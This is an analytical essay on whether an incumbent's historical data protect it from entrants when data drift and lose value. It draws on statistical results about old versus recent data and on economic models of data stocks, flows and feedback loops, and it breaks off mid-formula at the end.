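# Data as a Barrier to Entry: Whether Historical Data Protect an Incumbent When Newer Data Can Replace Them

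## What it means for old data to keep rivals out

An online shop that opened ten years ago may still have ten years of records of what its customers looked for, clicked on and bought. A shop that opened last year has one year of records, all of them recent. Both use their records to predict what a visitor wants, and the shop that predicts better should sell more. Competition lawyers and economists have argued for more than a decade about whether a history like the older shop's is a barrier to entry. Broadly, a barrier to entry is a cost or handicap that a firm trying to join the market (the entrant) faces but an established firm (the incumbent) does not, and that lets the incumbent keep its position.

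If the extra nine years of data protect the older shop, a regulator might order it to share them, or might block a merger that would combine two such histories, and a would-be entrant might do better to pick another market. If those data are out of date, an order to share them would give entrants little they could use.

### Stock, flow and age

A firm's data stock is everything it has accumulated so far, and its data flow is the rate at which it collects new data. Suppose the two shops have the same number of visitors and each gathers a million records a year. Their flows are equal, but the incumbent has a stock of ten million records and the entrant has one million. The incumbent also has last year's records, so the entrant's data cover no period missing from the incumbent's. The dispute is therefore about how much nine million older records add to one million recent ones. If the incumbent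 instead had ten times as many visitors, it would also have far more of last year's records, but that advantage comes from having more visitors, not from being older. Large old firms often have both advantages, so people easily confuse them.

If a firm collects data at a steady rate, its stock cannot exceed that rate multiplied by its retention period, the time it keeps records before deleting or anonymising them. A shop that gathers a million records a year and keeps them for eighteen months never holds more than one and a half million, however long it has been in business. An entrant that gathers records at the same rate catches up in eighteen months.

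More data improve predictions, but each additional record helps less than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. A model's learning curve shows how its prediction error changes with the amount of training data. Rubinfeld and Gal (2017), in *Access Barriers to Big Data*, give the simplest case, in which a firm estimates an average from randomly drawn records and accuracy grows with the square root of their number. Halving the error therefore takes four times the data. If the error is 1 with a million records, it is 0.5 with four million and 0.25 with sixteen million, so the first three million extra records remove twice as much error as the next twelve million.

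That arithmetic assumes that every record comes from the same unchanging process. Often the process changes, and old data then describe the present less well. This is called drift. In an example from *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021), a program that guesses the next word after "download windows" should have expected "XP" in 2002 and "10" in 2020. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of change. Old words and habits become rarer, and new ones appear that no old record could contain. More records from 2002 make the estimate of what people wanted in 2002 more exact, but they don't help predict what people want now if that has changed.

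Data lose their value faster in some uses than in others. Rubinfeld and Gal point out that finding the best route through traffic requires up-to-the-minute data, but identifying past trends in toy purchases does not. They write that old data can serve competing firms well enough when freshness matters little.

In a data feedback loop, more users give a firm more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. The loop depends on a continuing supply of new data, so an incumbent could delete everything older than a year and still sustain it, provided that a year's data were enough to make the product good.

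### Two definitions of a barrier

Economists have never agreed on what counts as a barrier to entry, and part of the dispute over data is about that definition. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the disagreement to Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956, Bain defined a barrier as an advantage of established sellers over potential entrants, measured by how far the established sellers could keep prices above the competitive level without drawing new firms in. In 1968, Stigler defined it as a cost of producing that firms seeking to enter an industry must bear and firms already in it do not.

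Bain's and Stigler's definitions of a barrier to entry treat economies of scale differently. Bain found that industries with large economies of scale and heavy capital requirements also had high profits, and he counted both features as barriers. Under Stigler's definition, neither is a barrier if the entrant has access to the same technology, because it can then build the same plant at the same cost. American courts have used both definitions. In 1984, a federal appeals court treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier in a case against AT&T. In 1986, another applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in an insurance market.

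A data stock divides the definitions in the same way. Suppose ten years of records let an incumbent charge more than the competitive price, and still nobody enters. That is a barrier in Bain's sense. It is not obviously one in Stigler's, because the entrant must spend money to collect records but so, once, did the incumbent. Manne, Morris and colleagues (2019), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, put exactly this argument to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They see no reason why data should cost an entrant more than they cost the incumbent, and expect that they will often cost less. (Their centre lives on voluntary contributions, some of them from corporations.)

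The argument has two weaknesses. The first is the word "once", because commentators dispute whether Stigler meant costs that incumbents do not bear today or costs that they never bore, as the Chilean competition-law centre CentroCompetencia notes. Records that an incumbent paid for long ago are a barrier if he meant "today" but not if he meant "never". The argument also assumes that the entrant can still get the same data. Rubinfeld and Gal describe a "temporal" barrier, with the example of aerial maps made before a natural disaster, which nobody can make afterwards. A new shop likewise cannot go back and observe the customers of eight years ago. If it needs those records and no one will sell them, their cost to the shop is in effect infinite, and they meet Stigler's definition on either reading.

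McAfee and Mialon propose to resolve the deadlock by keeping the name "economic barrier" for Stigler's kind and adding an "antitrust barrier", a cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than immediate entry at the same cost would. The antitrust definition seems to fit historical data better, since an entrant needs ten years to collect ten years of its own records, however much money it has. They also distinguish barriers that deter entry on their own from ancillary barriers, which only reinforce others. A stock of data could easily be ancillary. Slightly better predictions might not protect an incumbent if customers switch freely, but might matter a good deal if switching is inconvenient.

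Krzepicki, Wright and Yun (2020), in *The Impulse to Condemn the Strange*, would rather drop the term "barrier to entry", because people use it both for whatever slows entry and for whatever preserves excess profits in the long run. They would have analysts ask instead whether entry is likely, quick enough and large enough. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, keep the term but count an entry cost as a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than the intervention meant to cure it. That is a sensible test of whether a regulator should act, but a poor test of whether the incumbent is safe, because an entry cost can protect a firm for years even if removing it would hurt consumers more than leaving it in place.

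### Three premises

People who say that a data stock protects an incumbent seldom write the argument out. It needs three premises, and all of them have to hold:

1. Old data still improve the product.
2. An entrant cannot get the same improvement from recent data that it can collect or buy.
3. The resulting gap in quality decides which firm users choose.

Drift is the obvious reason old data might no longer improve the product, but there are others. The learning curve may now be so flat that nine million more records change nothing a user would notice, or the firm may not know how to use them. Krzepicki and colleagues divide the use of data into two stages, collecting them and turning them into something valuable, and point out that collection alone gives the firm only an opportunity.

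Whether an entrant can overcome an incumbent's data advantage depends on what data it can buy or collect itself. Manne and colleagues stress that two firms can hold the same information at the same time, and that many firms copy what they need from public web pages. Mahnke (2015), in *Big Data as a Barrier to Entry*, replies that data are not a commodity, since Google's data on where a phone went last weekend are no substitute for Facebook's data on its owner's school friends. His point also applies to the age of data, because a year of recent clicks may replace ten years of old ones in some industries but not in others.

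The claim that prediction quality decides which firm wins users gets the least attention, though the argument depends on it as much as on the other claims. Users also choose by price, design, privacy and habit, so an entrant with a different kind of product may win them even if its predictions are worse.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2017), in *Can Big Data Protect a Firm from Competition?*, reach nearly the same division using four conditions from management theory. A resource gives lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare, impossible to imitate and without substitutes. The first condition corresponds to the premise that old data help. Rarity and the difficulty of imitation correspond to the premise that an entrant cannot replace them. The lack of substitutes, by which they mean that there is no other route to success in the industry, corresponds to the premise that quality built on data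 decides who wins. They conclude that big data generally fail at least one of the four conditions. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, paid for the work. They barely discuss the age of data, apart from some closing advice to anticipate customers' changing needs.

No single kind of evidence tests the whole chain. Experiments that train one model on data of different ages show whether old data still help. Cases where a firm shortened its retention period show the same thing in a working product. Usage logs and field experiments trace the learning curve in live services, which gives an idea of how little data an entrant could manage with. Authorities and judges in competition cases, including the American case over Google's search engine, have had to consider whether rivals could rebuild or buy what the incumbent held. Firms that entered without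 any historical data provide some evidence on whether users care about the gap. They are weak evidence on the rest of the chain, because a firm that succeeded without old data may have done so despite a real handicap.

### The two camps

Some privacy regulators, policy organisations and businesses hold that big data form a "significant and durable" barrier to entry for online services and have entrenched large firms, according to Darren Tucker and Hill Wellford, who dispute this view in *Big Mistakes Regarding Big Data* (2014). American authorities have at times come close to it. In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which Abbott and Marar cite, the FTC and the Justice Department warn that a platform may weaken its rivals by acquiring data useful for matching, sorting or prediction and denying them to others. In an earlier investigation of the merger of Thomson and Reuters, led by Mahnke, the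 Justice Department had named building a reliable historical database among the obstacles to entry. The economists Prüfer and Schottmüller, in *Competing with Big Data* (2021), expect markets in which user data make quality cheaper to produce to move towards monopoly under very mild conditions.

On the other side, Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry called the data barrier "simply a myth" in Truth on the Market's *Debunking the Myth of a Data Barrier to Entry for Online Services* (2015). They argued that data are not exclusive, that a better product matters more than a bigger database, and that well-known internet firms began with little or no data. Four years later Manne and colleagues added that nobody had turned the feedback loop into a rigorous economic model. That objection no longer holds, since Prüfer and Schottmüller's paper contains one. Their remark that a platform's inferences about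 its users "can quickly become obsolete" holds up better, but they do little with it. Most of the sceptical case rests on how easily rivals can get data and how many other things matter, so it would be about as strong if data never aged.

The argument from age comes mainly from a smaller group. Valavi and colleagues (2020) argue that drift weakens the barrier a data stock creates, to the point where even an unlimited supply of old data is worth only a limited amount of current data. Rubinfeld and Gal, who think entry barriers are real in at least some data markets, accept that freshness can lower them by making past data less important.

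Yet drift can also support the opposite conclusion. According to *How Big Data Confers Market Power to Big Tech*, drift makes access to a continuous stream of data an advantage, one of several forces that together protect only the largest platforms. Valavi and colleagues also noted in 2021 that where data age fast, firms will try to enlarge their user base, which could lead to market dominance. The two conclusions are compatible because the first concerns the stock of old data and the second concerns the flow of new data. An entrant in a fast-changing market can do without data from the nine years it missed, but it still has to match what the incumbent collects this year, and an incumbent with ten times the users may collect ten times as much. In a slow-changing market, the entrant is also at a disadvantage for the years it missed, and the size of that disadvantage depends on how many recent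 records it takes to equal a given number of old ones.

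## Statistical theory: how much recent data equals a large old dataset

The number of recent records that equals a given number of old ones depends on the prediction task, the error measure and how much the world has changed. In their 2020 paper, Valavi and colleagues prove that this number has an upper limit, however many old records a firm holds. They conclude that an entrant with a limited but sufficient amount of recent data can build a more accurate model than a firm that relies on a large stock of old data. The limit is real, but it implies less about competition than they suggest, mainly because incumbents have recent data too.

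### Scoring a prediction

Valavi and colleagues measure error by cross-entropy loss, the usual score for programs that predict the next word in a text. Such a program assigns a probability to every possible word. Its loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next, so the loss is zero if that probability was 1 and large if it was close to 0. Cross-entropy is the average loss over many predictions.

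That average is the sum of entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Entropy is the loss that would remain even if the program knew the true probabilities, because people do not always write the same word after the same phrase. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when the program's probabilities are right.

Suppose that after "download windows" people now write "10" three times in four and "XP" one time in four. The entropy is 0.81 bits. A program that learned from older text, where the proportions were reversed, has a loss of 1.60 bits. The difference, 0.79 bits, is the divergence. More of the same old text cannot reduce it, because the program has already learned the old proportions perfectly.

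### The ceiling on old data

Proposition 1 in the 2020 paper is that an infinite dataset from the wrong distribution is worth only a finite amount of data from the right one. A program trained on unlimited text from an earlier date can reduce its loss only to the entropy plus the divergence. If the same program is trained on current text instead, its loss starts higher but falls towards the entropy as the text accumulates, so it drops below that level after a finite amount of text.

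That amount is the equivalent size of the unlimited old dataset. Any other old dataset also has an equivalent size, which is the amount of current data that would give the same loss. Effectiveness is equivalent size divided by actual size, and an effectiveness of 1 means that the old data are as useful as the same amount of current data. Medical statisticians use a similar measure when they add control patients from earlier trials to a new one. They express the old trials' contribution as a number of patients, called the "effective sample size", as *Incorporating historical control information in ANCOVA models using the meta‐analytic‐predictive approach* explains.

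The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler problem than word prediction. A shop wants to estimate the average value of an order. Single orders vary around that average with a variance of 100, and the average has moved by 1 since the shop collected its old records. The mean squared error of an estimate is its random error (a variance) plus the square of its systematic error. If the shop averages m old orders, the random part is 100/m and the systematic part is 1, which makes 100/m + 1. If it averages k current orders, the error is simply 100/k. The two are equal when

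k = 1/(1/m + 1/100).

A hundred old orders are therefore worth 50 current ones, a thousand are worth about 91, and a million are worth just under 100. Adding more old orders never raises their value above that of 100 current ones.

*Data enriched linear regression* (Chen, Owen and Shi, 2013) studies how to combine a small, carefully sampled dataset with a larger, less reliable one, a problem that arose at Google with consumer panels. It shows that, in general, a large but biased dataset adds at most as much information as σ²/δ² unbiased observations, where σ² is the noise variance and δ is the bias. In the shop example, σ² is 100 and δ, the shift in the average, is 1, so the old data are worth at most 100 recent observations. Halving the shift would quadruple that limit.

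By the shop's formula, the equivalent size is also always below both the number of old records and the ceiling, but at least half of the smaller of the two. The ceiling therefore hardly affects a firm whose number of old records is far below it. With a ceiling of 10,000, a thousand old orders are still worth 909 current ones.

For a language model, the ceiling also depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose the excess loss, meaning the loss above the entropy, is a/k^b, where k is the amount of data and a and b are constants. If D is the divergence, the ceiling is (a/D)^(1/b). In the shop b is 1, so halving D doubles the ceiling. If b is 0.1, the curve is much flatter, and halving D multiplies the ceiling by about a thousand. But on a curve this flat, a thousand times as much data only halves the excess loss. An entrant may therefore be short by an enormous number of records and still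 have a product that is only slightly worse.

### Why age matters more in a large dataset

Valavi and colleagues compare data of two ages with a substitution curve. It gives the factor by which equivalent size grows when a firm replaces records of one age with the same number of newer records. Proposition 2 is that this factor is larger for larger datasets.

The same is true of the shop, whose average order in the table has changed by 1 over the past year and by 2 over the past two years.

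| Number of old orders | Equivalent size if one year old | Effectiveness if one year old | Equivalent size if two years old | Gain from replacing two-year-old orders with one-year-old ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 7.1 | 1.3 times |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 20 | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.09 | 24 | 3.7 times |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 25 | 4 times |

Ten old orders are nearly as good as ten new ones, because chance variation between customers is so large that a shift of 1 in the average hardly matters. With a thousand orders, chance variation mostly averages out and the shift causes most of the error. A young firm with few records of its own therefore has good reason to use old data if it can get them, but a firm that already has millions of old records gains little from another million of the same age.

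The theory assumes that equivalent size falls steadily with age, which is usually reasonable, but not for seasonal data. Valavi and colleagues (2021) found that the value of old discussions about hockey rose and fell with the time of year, so last winter's records may predict this winter better than the newer records from last summer.

A discount based only on a record's age cannot be right, because effectiveness also depends on the size of the dataset. If a year-old record were always worth half a current one, enough year-old records would match a current dataset of any size, which Proposition 1 rules out. In the table, orders of the same age have an effectiveness of 0.91, 0.50 or 0.09, depending on how many there are.

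Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, reach this result from another direction. In their model, firms forecast something that keeps moving, and Ω stands for the precision of a firm's forecast, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. From one period to the next, the thing they forecast keeps a proportion ρ of its distance from its long-run average and also receives a random shock with variance σ². A firm that learns nothing new in the meantime loses this share of its knowledge:

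1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω).

Because the formula includes the precision Ω, a well-informed firm loses a larger share of its precision than a poorly informed firm facing the same drift. If ρ and σ² are both 1, a firm with ten of the shop's orders has a precision of 0.1 and loses 9 per cent of it. A firm with a thousand orders has a precision of 10 and loses 91 per cent. These losses match the effectiveness figures in the table, although the drift is a known shift in the table and random here.

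Under accounting rules, firms write off data over three years, as they do software, a rate Farboodi and Veldkamp put at about 30 per cent a year. They expect true rates to vary widely, with data on customers' locations and tastes losing value slowly and data on stock exchange orders losing it quickly. But they describe three kinds of economy in which a constant rate is a fair approximation. A constant rate is also roughly right for a firm whose precision hardly changes from year to year.

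Half-lives have the same limitation. Those that Valavi and colleagues measured in 2021 are all for datasets of 100 megabytes. If Proposition 2 holds, a larger collection of the same text would have a shorter half-life.

### Stocks built up over many years

So far each old dataset has come from a single date, but a firm's data usually cover many years. Valavi and colleagues show that such a dataset behaves like a sample from a blend of those years, with each year weighted by its share of the records. They summarise the dataset's age by its equivalent time, which is the age of a single-date dataset of the same size that would give the same loss.

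Suppose the shop has 200 current orders and 1,000 from ten years ago, and the average has moved by 1 at a steady pace over the decade. If the shop averages all 1,200 orders, the old ones pull its estimate off by 5/6. It would have the same error with 1,200 orders that were all a little over eight years old, so its equivalent time is about eight years.

Collecting twice as many records every year doubles the stock without changing the equivalent time. Keeping records for longer also enlarges the stock, but it makes the equivalent time older, which lowers the ceiling on equivalent size. A firm that keeps more history can therefore end up with a worse model even though it has more records.

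The remedy that Valavi and colleagues propose is to delete the oldest records a block at a time, which they call offloading. It works as follows:

1. Take the whole stock of n records and find its equivalent time.
2. Pick out the oldest block, of n₀ records, and find the equivalent time of the records that would remain.
3. Read from the substitution curve for n − n₀ records how much the more recent equivalent time multiplies the equivalent size.
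4. If that gain is larger than n/(n − n₀), delete the block and start again with the smaller stock. If not, stop.

The last step is to compare the gain in freshness with the loss in the number of orders. Deleting the shop's 1,000 old orders leaves it with a sixth of its data, so deletion is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 6. If the average had moved by 3 over the decade instead of by 1, the gain would be 13.5 and the shop should delete the old orders.

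With a shift of 1, the gain is only about 2.4, so under the rule the shop keeps the old orders. That is a mistake if the shop treats all its orders alike, because its average over all 1,200 is only as accurate as an average over 129 current orders, and it has 200 of those. The rule is too strict because it equates losing five sixths of the records with losing five sixths of their value, although most of those records added very little. In this example, every deletion that passes the test helps, but so would some that fail it.

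Valavi and colleagues also prove in the 2021 paper that if a deletion passes the test for slow-ageing data, it also passes for fast-ageing data. Firms in fast-changing markets therefore have reason to delete more and lose less by doing so.

### Whether old data do harm

In the 2020 paper, Valavi and colleagues argue that adding older data may make a model less accurate. Whether this happens in the shop depends on how it combines its old and current records. The table shows the results for 200 current orders and up to 1,000 old ones when the average has moved by 1.

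| What the shop does | Mean squared error | Worth this many current orders |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all 1,200 orders together | 0.78 | 129 |
| Uses the 200 current orders alone | 0.50 | 200 |
| Averages the 200 current orders with 67 of the old ones | 0.44 | 229 |
| Uses all 1,200 with the best weights | 0.34 | 291 |

Simple averaging raises the error here from 0.50 to 0.78, but it would help with fewer old orders. The error is lowest with about 67 old orders, returns to 0.50 with 200, and keeps rising beyond that. The best weights are 0.69 for the average of current orders and 0.31 for the average of old orders, so each current order counts eleven times as much as an old one. These weights make the error about a third lower than with current orders alone.

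Apart from the cost of storing them, old data therefore harm a firm only if it weights them badly, because it can always keep them from worsening its predictions by giving them a weight of zero. Valavi and colleagues similarly write that business value does not grow with the stock of data unless the firm offloads the less relevant part. Deleting records is a crude form of weighting in which each record counts either fully or not at all.

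The best weights depend on the size of the drift, which the firm does not know. It can estimate the drift by subtracting its current average from its old one. But the old average has random error too, so when the two samples are independent, this estimate is at least as uncertain as the current average the firm is trying to improve (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*). In the shop example, the true drift is 1 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.77, so the shop could easily estimate the drift at 0 or 2.

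For a single quantity such as this average, any method of combining the two datasets that beats current data alone at some levels of drift must do worse at others. Oberst and colleagues simulated several methods with 1,000 observations from each source. A simple one, which puts estimates into the formula for the best weight, beat current data alone as long as the bias from drift was below about two standard errors of the current average. Most of the methods did worst when the bias was between three and five standard errors, which is large enough to spoil the estimate but still hard to tell from chance. When drift is much larger, the firm notices it, and most of the methods then give the old data almost no weight.

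Real prediction models estimate many quantities at once, which helps the owner of old data. Chen and colleagues consider a linear regression with at least five coefficients, normally distributed errors and a modest amount of current data. They prove that combining old and current data, with weights the firm can compute from its own records, gives a lower expected error than using current data alone. This holds however large the bias is, although the improvement is slight when the bias is large. The lower error is the total over all the coefficients, and any one of them may still be estimated less accurately.

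A firm can also choose how far back to go without first measuring the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the error into a statistical part, which shrinks as the firm uses more of its recent records, and a drift part, which can grow as the records go further back. Their algorithm starts with the latest record and keeps doubling the number it uses until estimates from the longer and shorter histories differ by more than chance would explain.

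Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the guarantee a firm would have if it knew the drift and chose the best stretch of history. This is consistent with the result for a single average, because an error within a constant factor can still be somewhat larger than the error from current data alone. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses the same split to estimate the probabilities of a set of distinct outcomes, a problem similar to predicting the next word.

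Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm has to work with as little as one record from each moment. Most firms are better placed because they collect many records every day. They can compare periods, estimate the drift and weight their data accordingly, as in earlier work that Mazzetto and Upfal cite. An incumbent can therefore also use its history to estimate how fast its market usually changes, which takes records from more than one period.

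### How much recent data is sufficient

The claim that an entrant can overtake an incumbent assumes that the entrant has enough current data and the incumbent has only old data. In the shop's case, an entrant with 101 current orders would beat a rival with a million old ones. But an incumbent that is still trading has current orders too. If both firms have 200 current orders and the incumbent also has 1,000 old ones, the entrant's error is 0.50 and the incumbent's can be as low as 0.34. The entrant would need about 291 current orders to match that. The figures of 0.34 and 291 assume that the incumbent uses the best weights, so its real advantage is probably somewhat smaller.

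Valavi and colleagues' more careful claim, that drift weakens the barrier a stock of data creates, holds up well. The 1,000 old orders add the equivalent of 91 current ones, whether the incumbent has 200 current orders or 20,000. If both firms have 20,000 current orders, the incumbent's error is less than half of one per cent lower than the entrant's.

For the same reason, old data are most useful where current data are scarce. Chen and colleagues found the most meaningful gains in small subdivisions of their data, such as particular groups of consumers. A shop makes estimates for every product it sells, and many products sell rarely. If a product has 20 recent sales, the entrant's error is 5. An incumbent that also has 1,000 old sales of the product can reduce its error to 0.9, given the same shift of 1. The entrant may match the incumbent on popular products within months but stay behind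 on the rest for years.

However, an entrant does not have to rebuild the whole history. If the average order moves steadily by 0.1 a year, the ceiling is 10,000 for orders that are one year old, 2,500 at two years, 400 at five and 100 at ten. The most useful part of an incumbent's history is therefore the last few years, and an entrant that has operated for three years has its own records from that period.

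When drift is slow, the amount of recent data needed to match an old dataset can exceed what an entrant could ever collect. If the average order has moved by only 0.1 over the whole decade, the ceiling on ten-year-old orders is 10,000, and if it has moved by 0.01, the ceiling is a million. The bounds that Mazzetto and Upfal use also favor a longer history when drift is slow. If the drift is a thousand times slower, the best stretch of history to learn from is a hundred times longer.

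Proposition 1 still holds in such a market, since a million is finite, but it does not help an entrant that takes 200 orders a year. If the incumbent has a very large stock of old data and the ceiling is 10,000, that entrant would need about fifty years of orders to match the old data alone. During that time the average would keep moving, and the entrant's own early orders would also lose value.

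## Economic models: what changes when data lose value

While an entrant builds up its records, the incumbent keeps collecting too, and the older records of both firms lose value. The simplest way to follow all this is to measure a stock by the number of current records it is worth, and to suppose that it loses the same share of its value every year. If δ now stands for that share,

next stock = (1 − δ) × stock + flow.

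Suppose δ is 0.5 and the incumbent collects 10 records a year. Its stock settles at 20, where it loses as many records each year as it collects. An entrant that collects data at the same rate has 10 after one year, 15 after two and 17.5 after three, which is seven eighths of the incumbent's stock. If δ were 0.1, the incumbent's stock would settle at 100, and the entrant would have only about 27 after three years.

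An entrant that collects 1 record a year settles at a stock of 2, a tenth of the incumbent's 20. Every firm's stock settles at its flow divided by the loss rate δ, so the entrant would also settle at a tenth of the incumbent's stock if δ were 0.1 or 0.9. Faster loss helps an entrant with an equal flow catch up sooner, but it does not change the long-run ratio between the stocks of firms with different flows.

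The gap in quality also depends on the learning curve. In the table, a firm's error is 1 divided by the square root of its stock, and the incumbent's flow is again 10.

| Value lost each year | Incumbent's stock | Incumbent's error | Extra error of an entrant with the same flow, after three years | Extra error of an entrant with a tenth of the flow, once its stock has settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
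| 5% | 200 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 50 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

As data lose value faster, starting late becomes less of a disadvantage for an entrant, but collecting data slowly becomes more of one. Fast loss keeps every firm's stock of useful data small. This leaves firms on the steep early part of the learning curve, where a tenfold difference in data makes a large difference in error.

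If data lose value fast enough, an entrant that would otherwise only be delayed can be shut out permanently. Suppose that users will not consider a product built on fewer than 15 current records, and that the entrant collects 1 record a year. If data never lost value, it would reach 15 in 15 years. If data lose 5 per cent of their value a year, it needs about 27 years. At 50 per cent a year it never reaches 15, because its stock cannot exceed 2.

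Economists disagree about which of these effects matters more. Hagiu and Wright (2021) write in *Is knowledge power?* that if data depreciate quickly, the firm that is ahead cannot use them to gain a lasting advantage. That fits an entrant whose only disadvantage is a late start. For an entrant with few users, the table supports the warning from Valavi and colleagues that fast ageing rewards a larger user base. As data lose value, the barrier shifts from the stock of old data to the flow of new data. The market's openness then depends on whether an entrant can win a large flow of its own, and the formal models differ mostly on that point.

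Strategy researchers Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool described how a firm's assets build up and erode before anyone applied the idea to data. Their 1989 paper, *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compares a firm's know-how or reputation to the water in a bathtub. The firm can adjust the tap at once, but the water level changes only gradually, and some water leaks away as know-how becomes obsolete and customers forget.

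Dierickx and Cool ask how easily a rival could build up a similar stock of an asset. A firm that squeezes ten years of effort into one usually gets less for it, and a firm that already has a large stock may find it easier to add more. When old data lose value, a late entrant has less to catch up on. But if a large stock of data attracts users, the leader also collects new data faster than the entrant does.

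### When the thing to predict keeps moving

A constant δ is a simplification. The value of a real dataset often falls unevenly. Valavi and colleagues found that political discussions from 2012 lost most of their value in 2015 and early 2016, before an American presidential election. The rate also depends on how much a firm already knows, as Farboodi and Veldkamp's formula for the yearly loss showed. Their full updating rule adds the new data. Leaving out what a firm learns from its own output, it is

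next Ω = Ω/(ρ² + σ²Ω) + n × s,

where n is the number of new records and s is the precision that each one adds. As before, Ω is the precision of the firm's forecast, and ρ and σ² describe how the quantity it forecasts moves. The first term is what survives of the firm's old knowledge. It can never exceed 1/σ², however much the firm knew, which is the bounded value of old data in another form.

Under this rule, a firm's precision rises less than proportionally with its flow of data. Suppose that ρ and σ² are both 1 and that each order adds 0.01 to precision. A firm that takes 1,000 orders a year settles at a precision of 10.9, and one that takes 100 settles at 1.62. The larger firm has ten times the orders but only 6.7 times the precision, because it loses a larger share of what it knows each year.

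With very slow drift, the ratio falls to about 3.2, the square root of ten. With very fast drift, it approaches 10, because neither firm then keeps much information from earlier years. Under this rule, faster drift widens the proportional gap caused by unequal flows, but it also lets an entrant with an equal flow catch up quickly. The firm with 100 orders a year reaches a precision of 1 after one year, 1.5 after two and 1.6 after three, which is within about 1 per cent of its long-run level.

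In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, data are a by-product of transactions, so a firm that sells more also learns more. But the model assumes many firms that take prices as given. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, point out that an early version leaves out strategic behaviour by firms and decisions by consumers. The model is therefore better at explaining how fast knowledge decays than whether an incumbent could fight off an entrant.

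### When data attract the users who supply more data

In Prüfer and Schottmüller's feedback-loop model, two firms repeatedly choose how much to invest in quality, and user data lower the cost of that quality. As Hagiu and Wright describe the model, a firm's cost of quality depends on its sales in the previous period. This corresponds to δ = 1 in the stock equation, so older records matter only indirectly, through the quality and sales they helped the firm achieve.

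The market still tips towards monopoly. The firm with fewer users pays more for each improvement and knows that its larger rival can match it more cheaply, so it invests less and loses more users. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that once the market has tipped, neither firm has much reason to innovate, because the smaller one cannot catch up and the larger one faces little threat. The dominant firm may also be able to use its position to take over a connected market, and then others.

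This is the clearest theoretical evidence that a data barrier can exist without a long history. It also raises the question of whether faster loss of value weakens the feedback loop at all, which the stock equation answers if the flow of new data depends on the existing stock. Suppose two firms divide 20 new records a year between them, and a firm with 55 per cent of the data attracts 56 per cent of the users.

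If δ is 0.5, the firms hold 40 records in total, 22 at the larger firm and 18 at the smaller. A year later the larger firm has the equivalent of 11 old records plus 11.2 new ones, or 22.2 in total, and the smaller has 17.8. The lead has grown from 4 to 4.4, or by 10 per cent. If δ is 0.1, the firms hold 200 records, and the lead grows from 20 to 20.4, or by 2 per cent. The market tips faster when data lose value faster, because this year's division of the market then carries more weight relative to last year's.

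If the firm with 55 per cent of the data attracted only 54 per cent of the users, its lead would shrink by 10 per cent or 2 per cent instead. In this example, loss of value affects only how fast the market moves. The direction depends on how strongly users respond to a lead in data.

The answer changes if users respond to a firm's lead in number of records rather than its share of the total. Suppose that for each record by which the larger firm leads, it gains 0.3 more new records a year than its rival. Its lead then grows by 20 per cent a year if δ is 0.1 but shrinks by 20 per cent a year if δ is 0.5, so the loop no longer sustains the lead when data lose value quickly. This result requires each extra record to improve the product by the same amount, however many the firm already has. With the learning curve in the table above, a record adds more when stocks are small, so faster loss strengthens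 the loop. Faster loss can still weaken the loop if returns diminish only mildly.

David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues reach a similar result for production know-how in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (2010). Two firms compete on price for one buyer at a time. Each sale gives the seller a unit of know-how, which lowers its costs up to a point. In every period, each firm may forget a unit. A firm with e units forgets one with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^e, so a firm with more know-how is more likely to forget a unit. If δ is 0.05, that probability is 5 per cent for a firm with one unit and 40 per cent for a firm with ten.

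If firms keep all the know-how they gain from selling, both eventually reach their lowest cost, and the early leader's advantage disappears. But when know-how fades, a firm has to keep selling to maintain it. Suppose one firm wins 70 per cent of buyers and the other 30 per cent. Gains and losses of know-how then balance at about 23 units for the leader and about 7 for the follower. If costs stop falling at 15 units, the leader stays at the lowest cost and the follower never reaches it.

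Both firms have a further reason to cut prices, because a sale adds to the winner's know-how while the loser's decays. Besanko and colleagues find that forgetting can produce anything from moderate leadership to absolute dominance, and that the same market can have several equilibria. Forgetting can therefore increase concentration, although neither firm could build a lead if know-how vanished almost at once. The result applies to data only where the product stops improving after some amount of data. In such a market, the smaller firm would eventually catch up if data kept their value, but may not if they lose it.

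### Paying for users

In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, firms compete by investing in quality. The model has no prices, so a firm cannot temporarily charge less to build up a user base. Firms can do this in Hagiu and Wright's model, and entry becomes much easier.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms compete on price over infinitely many periods, and in each period all the buyers choose the firm with the better offer. A product's value to a buyer is its standalone value plus the value of what the firm has learned from past sales. Both firms know everything about each other, and neither ever loses what it has learned.

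The entrant wins if its standalone value exceeds the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − d) × [gap₀ + d × gap₁ + d² × gap₂ + …].

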